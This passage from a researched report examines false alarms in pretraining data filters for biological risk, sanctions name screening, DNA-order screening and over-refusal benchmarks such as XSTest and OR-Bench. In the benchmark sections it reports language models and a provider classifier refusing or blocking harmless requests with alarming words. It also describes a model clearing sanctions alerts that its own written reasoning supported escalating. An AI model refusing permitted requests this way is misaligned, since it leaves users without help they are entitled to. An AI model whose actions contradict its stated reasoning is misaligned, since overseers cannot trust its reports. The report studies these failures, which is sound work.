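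They needed examples of what to remove, and used 24,453 biology papers from an existing research collection called WMDP. The papers deal with subjects close to biological weapons, such as the genetics of dangerous viruses, and serve as a stand-in, or proxy, for truly hazardous documents. The team built its term list from 15,231 of them in three steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted scientific terms from each paper that were unlikely to appear in general text.
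2. The same model checked whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk.
3. The team kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the biology papers.

The final list has 6,178 terms. A document with at least two of them goes on to the second stage, and all other documents stay in the training data. The first step should exclude most words that also have an everyday sense, so the list probably causes few wrong-sense errors. Much of the remaining technical vocabulary is also common in harmless biology, which makes topic errors likely.

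The team's tests support this. On a test set of mostly biology papers and rewritten versions of them, the list had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3%. Given the set's composition, these figures imply that the list flagged about 53% of the harmless documents, most of which came from general biology.

Precision fell to 44.0% on a second test set that added web pages, but this figure is hard to interpret because the list had already flagged all the added pages. In preparation for the second stage, Llama classed only about 8,500 of roughly 75,000 web pages flagged by the list (11%) as proxy material. If the sample was typical and the labels were right, nearly nine in ten of the web pages that the list flagged were harmless.

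### The classifier behind the list

The second stage is a version of ModernBERT, a newer variant of BERT that can process several thousand words at once, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. Almost all the original examples were scientific papers, so the team used a language model to rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles, and added the web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier splits a long document into chunks and scores each one. The pipeline removes the document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

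Training began with pretraining on about 410 million web documents, followed by a shorter "annealing" phase on 89 million documents with a larger share of science. The table shows how much each filter removed. The figures for the higher threshold come from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), the conference version of the paper.

| Filter | Removed from pretraining data | Removed from annealing data |
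|---|---|---|
| Term list alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Term list, then classifier with threshold 0.0105 | | 4.96% |
| Term list, then classifier with threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

At the lower threshold, the classifier cleared 47% of the annealing documents that the list had escalated. At a threshold of 0.5, it cleared 78% of them and 89% of the escalated pretraining documents. It removed the other 11% of the pretraining documents, the same share that Llama had labelled as proxy material. This match is weak evidence of accuracy because the classifier had learned partly from Llama's labels.

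The second stage reduces false positives but adds false negatives, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. It processes only the documents that the list escalates, so the cascade's recall cannot exceed the list's 98%. Because the list had already cleared more than 90% of the documents, building and running the pipeline took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

### What the models kept and lost

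The team trained a separate model for each filter and tested each one on questions about the proxy material. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt lists all four answers. In the "cloze" version, the prompt doesn't list the alternatives, and the team checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either version. The general score averages four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

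| Filter in both phases | Proxy questions, multiple choice | Proxy questions, cloze | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Term list alone | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Term list, then classifier (0.0105) | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |

The classifier returned many documents to the training data, but the model learned hardly any more of the proxy material. Its general score was also 1.8 points higher than with the list alone. Most of that gain came from one reading test, on which the model trained with no filter did no better than the one trained with the list alone, so the gain may partly be chance variation between training runs. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the scores were 44.9% with no filter, 43.2% with the list and 43.9% with both stages.

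Over-filtering would likely show up in a model's knowledge of general biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with high-school and college questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because those overlap too much with the proxy material. They describe the effect on general capabilities, which include these questions, as minor. A filter can evidently remove much specialised knowledge and leave textbook biology mostly intact. But these questions are a poor guide to research-level biology, where a list that flags half of general biology papers would probably do more damage.

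The filtered models could still use proxy information when someone supplied it in the prompt. This is a weakness for open-weight models, but the 2025 paper notes that companies offering closed models could benefit from it by connecting the model to a database of dual-use knowledge only when it serves trusted users.

### Anthropic's comparison of filters

In August 2025 Anthropic published a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of detecting harmful documents. The method that needed the least compute measured how densely names from a list occurred in a document. The one that needed the most used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to flag documents that broke a written set of rules.

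The team scored most of the methods by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples reached 0.94. The team had designed the name list to catch only some kinds of harm, so they didn't score it by F1.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole training collection would have cost too much, so the team based its filters on the small model. They tested the small model alone, with the name list flagging documents in parallel, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step. Adding the name list did not consistently help, perhaps because the small model already caught most documents containing those names. The two-step filter did worse than the small model alone, and the model trained on the data it had filtered scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained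 on unfiltered data.

In a cascade, a second stage that reads context can make the filter worse even if it scores well on a test set. The second step here had the best F1 score of all, but the test documents were synthetic answers that Claude had written to harmless and hazardous science questions. The team suspects that real training documents differed too much from these.

The small model alone cut accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

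(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The same formula gives a 43% reduction on the multiple-choice questions for the two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance*. The experiments used different models, and Anthropic's covered more kinds of weapon, so the gap is weak evidence of which filter is better. O'Brien has described the two teams' results as similar.

At the threshold they chose, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in any harmless ability they measured. More aggressive filtering mainly reduced knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. The term list in *Deep Ignorance* produced the same pattern of topic errors.

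Both teams removed whole documents. A follow-up study by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, so that a model could still learn from the rest of a useful article that contained a hazardous passage. The researchers used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Filtering tokens gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping knowledge of related fields than filtering documents did. Judging smaller pieces of text might also reduce false alarms in a misuse classifier, but an experiment on training data cannot show that.

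### From documents to live requests

A threshold that suits training data may be wrong for a live service, because the costs of errors differ. Suppose a classifier's score p is the true probability that an item is hazardous. Let M be the cost of missing a hazardous item and F the cost of flagging a harmless one. Passing the item costs p × M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × F. Flagging is therefore the better choice when

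p > F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold is 0.5. A threshold of 0.0105 makes sense if a miss is about 94 times as bad as a false alarm. O'Brien and colleagues did not derive their threshold this way, and their classifier's scores may not be true probabilities, but they chose to remove too much rather than too little.

That choice is reasonable for training data. When the filter wrongly drops a document, other documents usually contain the same facts, and the developer can add harmless text to make up for the loss, whereas a user whose request is blocked has no such substitute. In one version of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

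The harm from a miss also differs between the two settings. One hazardous document among hundreds of millions may teach a model very little, whereas a missed request can give a malicious user the answer directly. On the other hand, a company can review logs and suspend accounts, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A developer therefore should not copy a threshold from one setting to the other. The live threshold should not always be higher, however, because only the ratio of M to F matters, and both values differ between the settings.

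The published rates also suggest that these filters would need changes before they could screen requests. Even with the threshold at 0.5, the *Deep Ignorance* cascade removed 0.94% of web documents, about nine times the 0.1% of conversations that Cunningham and colleagues allowed several of their classifiers to refuse. The comparison is rough, because a long document has many chunks and any one of them can trigger removal. A rule that requires two listed terms also suits a long article better than a one-line question.

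When a training filter drops harmless biology papers, every user of the model is slightly worse off, whereas false alarms from a live classifier with the same weakness would mainly affect biologists.

A second stage with more context can still help in live use. Anthropic found that its nuclear weapons classifier had flagged harmless conversations about current events. A later review of several flagged conversations together correctly identified them as harmless.

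## Screening customers, goods and DNA orders

Banks, exporters and DNA manufacturers used matching software long before AI companies did, and most of what their software flags is also harmless. A bank customer may share a name with a sanctioned person, a brewery's tank may share a name with equipment that can grow pathogens, and a harmless bacterium shares many genes with a dangerous one. Official guidance describes how to resolve such matches, and researchers have tested some of the methods.

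### From a name to an alert

Denied-party screening means checking customers and trading partners against official lists of people, companies and ships that a firm may not freely do business with. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries*, new US sanctions listings rose from 880 in 2017 to over 3,000 in 2024, and businesses have told the department that they spend significant resources reviewing false positives.

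The software first normalises each name by rewriting it in a standard form. It typically converts the name to lower case, removes punctuation and expands abbreviations, so that "Ltd." and "Limited" become the same word. Some systems also ignore words that reveal little about identity. The International Trade Administration's *CSL Search* (2025), a US government search page for exporters, explains that "Water Corporation" returns the same results as "Water".

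Normalisation can itself introduce wrong-sense errors. A rule that expands "St." to "street" works for most addresses but garbles St. Mary's Lane, where "St." means "saint". Allen and Hatfield (2025) give this example in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a US Federal Reserve Board working paper, and note that avoiding such errors requires complex rules for exceptions.

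The software then scores how similar two names are, so that a spelling mistake doesn't hide a match. Approximate string matching, or fuzzy matching, covers many ways of doing this. One of the oldest is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. If d is that number, a common score is

similarity = 100 × (1 − d / length of the longer string)

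The table applies the formula to three addresses from Allen and Hatfield's test data, without normalising them first.

| Compared with "Via Lorenzo Rocci 14" | Same address? | Edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Via Lorenzo Ricci 12 | No | 2 | 90 |
| Via L. Rocci, No. 14 | Yes | 11 | 45 |

Edit distance gives the wrong address twice the score of the right one because it counts characters, not their meaning. Other algorithms make different mistakes. *Sanctions List Search Tool* describes the free search page of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers US sanctions. The page combines Jaro-Winkler, which gives extra weight to the start of a name, with Soundex, which compares how names sound and treats "Smith" and "Smyth" as equal. It scores the whole name and its separate parts, then reports the higher result.

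A firm must also choose the match threshold. OFAC does not recommend one because the circumstances of each search differ, and leaves each firm to choose based on its assessment of its risks.

### Two people with one name

Suppose a sanctions list includes Anton Weber, an Austrian born on 3 March 1961. He and the customers below are invented. A bank screens three customers against the list using edit distance, with an alert threshold of 85, and all three trigger alerts.

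| Customer | Name score | Birth date | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anton Weber, British | 100 | 19 August 1994 | Clears the alert |
| Anton Webber, Austrian | 92 | 3 March 1961 | Escalates the alert |
| Anton Weber, nationality unknown | 100 | Not on file | Asks for more information |

Raising the threshold cannot remove the first alert, because it already has the highest possible score, 100. A threshold of 95 would keep that false alarm and clear the second customer, who is probably the man on the list with an extra letter in his surname. The first customer's name is identical to the listed name, just as the two senses of "strain" are spelled the same, so only other information can distinguish the customer from the listed party.

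That information comes from secondary identifiers such as birth date, nationality, address and passport number. OFAC's advice on using them, revised in September 2026, is that a firm should compare the whole list entry with what it knows about the customer. The firm may need to ask for documents. If very few details agree, the match may not be valid. The transaction may go ahead once the firm can reasonably rule the match out. If several details agree and nothing rules the match out, the firm follows its procedures for a likely match. OFAC also warns that a person's name can match the name of a ship.

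In its *Sanctions Screening Guidance*, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, likewise treats an alert as only a first step and not in itself a sign of sanctions risk. Trained staff review the alert and record their reasons, and some banks require a second person to approve each decision. Banks can also keep "Good Guys" lists to suppress common false alarms that staff would otherwise have to review manually each time.

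None of this works if the list lacks identifying details. In May 2026 the U.S. Treasury removed 76 outdated entries, including some for people whose entries had too little detail for screening. In July it removed 84 more and improved the identifying details on 22 others, according to its *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*. The Treasury can therefore reduce false alarms by editing the list, without any change to the matching software.

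OFAC treats weak aliases separately from other names. Its *Weak Aliases* defines them as broad or generic names likely to cause many false hits, such as "Ahmed the Tall". In a review of all the aliases on OFAC's main list, a program picked out names that were very short, contained digits or resembled nicknames, among other criteria, and experts then decided on each one. OFAC does not expect firms to search for weak aliases, but firms may use them to help confirm a match that other information has raised. Culotta's flu tracker, by contrast, dropped the ambiguous word "fever" altogether. A transaction whose only link to a sanctioned person is a weak alias will probably pass. OFAC accepts this, and generally does not fine a firm for such a transaction if the firm had no other reason to know of the link and has a rigorous compliance programme.

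### The Federal Reserve study

Allen and Hatfield tested whether language models compare names and addresses better than fuzzy matching does. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists, covering ten countries, and left out personal names because many are phonetic transliterations. They paired each string with an identical string, an unrelated one, a variant with the same meaning and a similar string with a different meaning, which made 2,756 pairs. GPT-4o wrote the variants and the similar strings, and the researchers checked its output in small batches.

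Four large and four small language models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon scored every pair from 0 to 100. Allen and Hatfield compared the results with several fuzzy methods at thresholds of 80, 85, 90 and 95. The best fuzzy method used normalised text and chose among several algorithms based on string length. On average, the large models produced 92% fewer false positives than this method and found about 11% more of the true matches. The small models produced 80% fewer false positives and found the same proportion of additional true matches.

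The large models found 40% more true matches than the average of four simpler fuzzy methods on raw text, but only about 17% more once the text was normalised. Much of their apparent advantage in detection therefore came from abbreviations that a short substitution table can handle. The large models reduced false positives by around 90% in all the comparisons.

These percentages are relative to the fuzzy methods' results, so they are not error rates that a bank could expect. Half the pairs in the test were true matches, whereas almost none are in a bank's daily screening. What counts as a false positive also depends on the rule in force. Allen and Hatfield's instructions gave the models "50 Anson Rd." and "50 Anston St." as an example of addresses that probably do not match. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Frequently Asked Questions Address Screening* (2024),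 tells exporters to treat an address as a match if it differs only in the type of road or slightly in the spelling of the road's name, or if such differences leave them unsure. A model that follows the study's examples might clear alerts that the bureau wants an exporter to investigate.

The language models were also far slower. The fuzzy methods compared 400 pairs in about 7 milliseconds, and the table gives the language models' times for the same pairs.

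| System | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores every pair | 179.8 seconds | 135.2 seconds |
| Cascade, average of four models | 99.3 seconds | 82.2 seconds |
| Cascade, fastest model | 49.4 seconds | 45.6 seconds |

The cascade first looks for an exact match and returns a score of 100 if it finds one. Otherwise it computes a fuzzy score, treats anything below 45 as a non-match and anything above 98 as a match, and sends only the pairs in between to the language model. Accuracy was almost the same as when the model scored every pair. But Allen and Hatfield chose the two limits by looking at how fuzzy scores related to screening outcomes, apparently in the same data they used to measure accuracy, so the cascade might do somewhat worse on new names.

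The cascade would not help the British Anton Weber. His name matches the list exactly, so the first step returns 100 without using the language model. Even if the model scored the pair, its input would be two identical names and no birth dates. The study shows that language models are better at recognising variants of one name, but telling apart two people who share a name is a different problem.

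### Checks that use the whole record

Models do have that chance when they receive complete records. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) presents 755,540 labelled pairs of records from OpenSanctions, which combines public sanctions lists and similar data. One pair describes two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who have the same name but different fathers and identity numbers. The rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions had been using gave the pair a score of 0.98 out of 1.

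GPT-4o had the best F1 score on the set, 99.0% against 91.3% for the rules. F1 understates the difference, because 76.9% of the pairs were true matches and a system that always answered "match" would have scored 87.0%. The false-positive rate, derived from the published precision and recall, is more informative. The rules had 84.5% precision and 99.4% recall, which implies that they wrongly matched about 61% of the pairs that were different. An open-weight model small enough for a firm to run itself had 98.6% precision and 97.9% recall, which implies a false-positive rate of about 5%. The pairs were unusually hard, since an earlier filter had removed records with nothing in common. But the model missed 2.1% of true matches, compared with 0.6% for the rules.

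Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, measured both errors in a process closer to a bank's. The test used the UK and EU sanctions lists and 12,200 synthetic customers, 1,200 of whom represented people on the lists. Many of the others had the same name as a listed person or a similar one. Fuzzy matching raised the alerts. Simple rules and three open-weight language models then decided which alerts to escalate to an investigator, under a written policy that required them to overlook small discrepancies in birth dates.

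| Second check | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened | Listed people with an alert who were not escalated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 135.5 | 0% |
| Birth date must match exactly | 24.4 | About half |
| Birth date may differ slightly | 24.4 | 0% |
| Language model | 0.6 to 16.9 | 1.6% to 2.2% |

The tolerant date rule removed 82% of the unnecessary escalations and missed no one on the list. The strict rule escalated as many innocent customers as the tolerant rule but missed about half of the listed people, because Huyut had given half of them a small discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month. A second identifier can evidently do great harm if the system treats every mismatch as proof that the customer is not the listed person.

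The tolerant rule missed no one in the table partly because of how the test was designed. Huyut intended no listed person to have a clearly conflicting birth date, but a programming error gave one to 21 of them. The original analysis included these people, so the rule appeared to miss 1.8%, and the language models appeared to be about as safe as the rule. The table excludes them. The rule would still miss a real listed customer whose record had a badly wrong birth date.

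The models escalated fewer innocent customers than the rule because they could also judge that two similar surnames were different names. But each model missed listed people. One treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, another mistook typing variants for different names, and the third cleared alerts even when its written reasoning supported escalating them. Huyut concludes that such models can reduce the work, but only if a fixed date check comes first and every doubt about a name is escalated.

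The second check could not recover anyone the fuzzy matching had missed. Fuzzy matching found every customer whose name matched the list exactly, but only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. Adding a search by embeddings raised that share to 74%. These missed customers were the largest losses in the whole process, and evaluating the second check alone would not have revealed them.

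### Goods defined by what they can do

Export controls also cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Product names alone would be a poor basis for listing them. "Fermenter" can mean a brewer's tank or a vessel for growing bacteria in a vaccine plant, and "centrifuge" can mean a machine that separates blood samples or one that enriches uranium. A list of names would block a lot of harmless trade and miss the same machines when they were sold under other names.

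Control lists therefore describe many items by measurable properties. The US Commerce Control List, for example, describes machine tools by number of axes and positioning accuracy, lasers by wavelength and output power, and fermenters by volume and type of use. Engineers can check these properties against a specification sheet and should reach the same answer whatever the product is called. This avoids both confusion over names and most topic errors, such as requiring a licence for an ordinary laser pointer just because it is a laser.

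However, exporters cannot tell from technical parameters what a buyer intends, because the same fermenter could serve a vaccine company or a weapons programme. The need for a US licence therefore depends on the item's control status, destination, end use and end user (BIS, 2024). Dunlap Bennett & Ludwig's *Navigating Restricted Parties Lists in the United States* quotes the rule against knowingly exporting any item covered by the regulations for a prohibited end use or to a prohibited end user without a licence. Exporters also have to research their customers because this rule can apply even to goods that are not on the control list, according to *Export due diligence measures highlighted in BIS guidance*.

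A system that restricts particular biological tasks rather than all of biology follows the same reasoning. But when reviewers disagree about a request in ordinary language, they have no specification sheet to settle the matter.

### Harmless genes in DNA orders

Laboratories can order DNA by sending a company the sequence of letters they want. In 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services recommended that companies screen the sequences and the customers. Large manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* describes this protocol, under which members compare each order with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins.

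Consortium members check both the DNA letters in an order and the proteins they could encode. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, and a reading can start at any of three positions on either strand, so every sequence has six possible translations into protein. Members check all six to assess what the order would produce, according to *Safety by design*. The review also calls the high rate of false positives a major challenge, because each one requires manual work.

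Many false alarms happen because related organisms inherit the same genes from a common ancestor. Every bacterium needs genes for copying its DNA and using nutrients, and in a dangerous species these may be nearly identical to those in a harmless relative. *Clostridium sporogenes* is a close relative of *Clostridium botulinum*, the bacterium that causes botulism, but does not make its toxin. *SeqScreen*, which introduced a tool for predicting what sequences do, compared DNA fragments from a *C. sporogenes* sample with a database of regulated organisms, and 98.28% of them matched *C. botulinum*. This resembles a topic error more than a confusion of names, because the fragments do resemble the pathogen's DNA, but nearly all of that DNA has nothing to do with disease.

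A "best match" test, which the 2010 guidance recommended, resolves some of these alarms. The screener compares the order with a broad collection of known sequences, including those from harmless organisms, and finds the closest match. If a gene matches a regulated bacterium at 97% of its positions and a harmless soil bacterium at 100% (invented figures), the soil bacterium is the best match. A screener using a database of only pathogens would have flagged the gene, because there was nothing harmless to compare it with. Likewise, the toy classifier flagged every use of "strain" because its training set contained no harmless examples of the word.

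Some genes from regulated organisms are harmless, so the screener also has to consider function. According to *Safety by design*, current controls for bacteria, fungi and parasites concentrate on genes that "endow or enhance" the ability to cause disease. The rules often exempt particular vaccine strains and inactivated forms of a pathogen. In one test, a screen based on a list of organisms flagged two harmless proteins from the vaccinia virus, which has long served as a smallpox vaccine. SeqScreen assigned neither protein a dangerous function.

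*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes the screening system SecureDNA and a test of how common these alarms are in real orders. The test used over 150,000 sequences that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers.

| Result | Share of sequences |
|---|---|
| No match to the database | 96% |
| Match found only in unregulated sequences | 2.6% |
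| Match to a "common" sequence that many laboratories use | 0.45% |
| Match to a controlled organism or a human virus | 0.85% |

The "common" sequences came from a regulated organism or a human virus, but biotechnologists use them routinely. One is a stretch of cytomegalovirus DNA that switches genes on. SecureDNA recognises these sequences and lets them through, much as a bank's "Good Guys" list suppresses known false alarms.

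The team then examined the sequences in the last group by hand. Harmless genes from regulated microbes made up 0.133% of all the sequences. Another 0.455% came from unregulated viruses that can infect people, which several manufacturers had asked to be alerted to. More than half of the flags in this group therefore came from a decision about what to screen for, so better matching would not remove them.

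The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sent a blinded set of sequences to the developers of several screening tools. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool had a recall above 95% and an accuracy above 97%. When a tool's results differed from the institute's labels, the cause was often a different definition of a "sequence of concern".

When the sequence does come from a regulated pathogen and could contribute to disease, further analysis of the DNA cannot show whether the order is legitimate, since a vaccine developer may need that gene. Under the protocol, consortium members therefore check the customer. They supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government laboratories, universities, non-profit research institutions and companies that demonstrably do legitimate research.

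### What carries over to chat requests

A misuse classifier can treat the rest of a request as a second identifier. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) compares this use of context to a conversation among friends. If someone asks "Which Stephen?", the others mention the school he went to rather than his tax number. Similarly, "muscle" or "runner" indicates which meaning of "strain" a user intends. Huyut's results suggest that such context can remove most false alarms caused by a shared name, but also that the rule for weighing it needs testing on hazardous cases.

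The evidence is weaker in a chat, however, because the user supplies both the ambiguous word and its context, whereas a bank takes a birth date from a passport or another document that the customer did not write. Context can therefore correct an honest misunderstanding more reliably than it can establish what someone intends, and it does not help with topic errors.

Biosecurity classifiers for chatbots can also use staged review, as the cascades in earlier sections show, but with much less time. A bank can hold a payment while an investigator asks for documents, and a DNA company can call a laboratory before it ships an order. Someone using a chatbot expects a reply within seconds, so the second stage usually has to be another program. People can still review logs afterwards and correct the system, but too late to help the blocked user.

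Denied-party screening differs from chat screening mainly in that it uses a fixed list and its question has a factual answer. The customer either is the Anton Weber on the list or is not. DNA screeners also compare an exact sequence with known ones, even if they disagree about which of those are dangerous. A chat request can express the same task in many ways, and a dual-use request may have no correct label. A low error rate in sanctions screening is therefore weak evidence that a similar design would work as well on chat.

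When sequence analysis cannot settle a case, DNA companies check the customer. A chat service can do the same only if it knows who is asking, and most have little more than an email address or a payment card. Separate access for vetted researchers may resolve many dual-use requests from established laboratories, but it does little for students or patients with a single question, who are unlikely to apply.

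## Tests that use alarming words in harmless requests

A language model usually has to infer which sense of a word the user means from the request alone. Researchers have tested how well models do this by writing harmless requests that contain alarming words. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process, for example, has probably reacted to the wrong sense of "kill". These tests are the most direct published evidence on words with two senses, but nearly all of them were run on general-purpose models that answer or refuse requests themselves, not on dedicated biology classifiers.

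### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. Two of the types, homonyms and figurative language, depend on the sense of a word, as in questions about where to buy a can of coke or how to kill time at an airport. In most of the other types, the alarming word or subject keeps its usual sense and something else makes the prompt safe, as in a request to define LSD or a question about a video game weapon or a historical massacre. Refusing one of these prompts is closer to a topic error than to a mistake about a word's meaning.

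A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts, so the team also wrote 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. They changed as few words of the safe prompts as possible, for instance by replacing the computer process with a person. The safe prompts measure false positives, and the unsafe ones measure recall.

The team tested three models. For two of them, it compared versions with and without a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. Three of the researchers labelled the answers by hand. A partial refusal mixes refusal and help, as when a model warns that killing time is unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time.

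| Model | Homonyms, full refusal | Homonyms, partial refusal | All safe prompts, full refusal | Unsafe prompts, full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 28% | 24% | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 8% | 8% | 14% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 8% | 0% | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 6.4% | 97.5% |

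Without a system prompt, Mistral had a perfect score on the homonym prompts, but it also answered most of the unsafe prompts, so the score is little evidence that it can tell safe requests from unsafe ones. With the safety prompt, it answered far fewer unsafe prompts but refused 2 of the 25 homonym prompts. Llama 2's original system prompt was a much worse tradeoff. Removing it reduced full refusals of homonym prompts from 7 to 2, and the model still refused every unsafe prompt at least in part.

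GPT-4 fully or partly refused only 21 safe prompts, none of them in the homonym or figurative types. Thirteen of the 21 asked for private details of fictional characters, and GPT-4 fully refused them all. Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused many more prompts of every kind. It fully refused 20% of the homonym and figurative prompts and 42.5% of the other safe prompts. Including partial refusals, the shares were 66% and 58%.

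Twenty-five homonym prompts are too few to establish a low error rate. A model that refuses none of them could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 11%, by the formula from *BioFirewall* described earlier. Röttger and colleagues warn that the test can reveal a model's weaknesses, but that passing it does not prove general strength.

They also tried counting refusals automatically, by looking for stock openings such as "I'm sorry". This method gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13.2% on safe prompts, compared with 8.4% when counted by hand. In one miscounted answer, "sorry" expressed sympathy about the user's dead hamster rather than a refusal.

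### OR-Bench and XSB

XSTest soon became easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*. They had a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite each into five that sounded similar but were meant to be safe. Three other models then voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe. The test has 80,000 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. About 1,000 of the safe prompts form a harder subset that several leading models had refused.

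Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Most developers had evidently reduced one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Refusals on the hard subset of safe prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7% between an early and a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the later version rejected only 62% of the toxic prompts. The trade-off was avoidable, since GPT-4 models refused about as few safe prompts as the later GPT-3.5 Turbo and rejected many more toxic ones.

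OR-Bench groups its prompts by type of harm, such as violence or privacy, rather than by type of wording, so its results cannot show how many refusals came from reading a word in the wrong sense. Its labels are also less certain than XSTest's. Cui and colleagues found that their three-model vote accepted 16% of toxic prompts as safe. They calculate that if a tenth of the candidate prompts were toxic, 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be toxic, although they think the true share of toxic candidates is lower. That would be up to about 1,400 prompts, roughly the size of the hard subset. The mislabelled prompts may be concentrated in that subset, because it consists of prompts that several models refused, and models refuse toxic prompts more readily.

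The voting models were themselves oversensitive to certain keywords. To correct for this, the team had a model without safety training answer the prompts that the voting models had flagged, then had the voting models judge the answers. If they judged an answer safe, the team added its prompt to the test.

In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) went back to sorting prompts by wording. Their test, XSB, has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, and 25 of the safe ones use homonyms. The table shows how many of the homonym prompts each model refused.

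| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-Coder (16 billion parameters) | 1 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters) | 3 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

The two models that did worse are much smaller than the others, and one specialises in programming and the other in images. But size alone does not explain the errors, since Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters did worse on XSTest than Mistral with 7 billion. Qwen2-VL also refused the largest share of unsafe prompts, about 91% compared with 81% for DeepSeek-R1, so part of the difference is probably that it refuses prompts more readily in general.

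Both smaller models refused questions about fictional characters' private details far more often than questions containing homonyms. Qwen2-VL fully refused 48% of the fiction questions, and DeepSeek-Coder refused 64%. All four models answered every request for a definition or a basic fact about something dangerous.

### Models and classifiers in 2026

The leading models now rarely refuse XSTest's safe prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores of 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.97 for GPT-5 and 0.99 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, out of 1. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between good models.

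Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran both older tests on six models in August 2026 and counted blocks by the provider's classifier separately from refusals written by the model. Classifiers blocked a substantial share of requests only for Claude Opus 5.

| Source of the refusal | XSTest, safe prompts | OR-Bench, hard subset |
|---|---|---|
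| Classifier in front of Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% |

The classifier's XSTest result is the published figure that comes closest to measuring how a deployed misuse classifier handles words with two senses. The classifier blocked 3 of the 250 safe prompts, so it blocked at most 3 of the 25 homonym prompts. It also blocked none of the 300 prompts in OKTest, another set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

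This is encouraging, but the classifier may have passed these prompts because they concern harms it does not screen for. Jordan also used StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts. The classifier blocked 16.3% of them, and Opus 5 refused another 80.8%. A classifier that does not block most requests about violence and crime is unlikely to flag "kill" or "coke", even if it flags harmless uses of "culture" or "strain".

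The classifier blocked OR-Bench's hard prompts about as often as StrongREJECT's harmful ones. Some of those blocks may be correct, given the doubts about the labels. Still, the classifier caused nearly three-quarters of the refusals an Opus 5 user would have seen on the hard subset.

### How a model learns the shortcut

Röttger and colleagues suggest that models refuse harmless prompts because of lexical overfitting, in which a model learns to associate a particular word with refusal and gives too little weight to the rest of the sentence. If "killing" appeared almost only in harmful requests during Llama 2's safety training, the model could have learned to refuse any request containing the word. The team could not check this because Meta had not published the training data.

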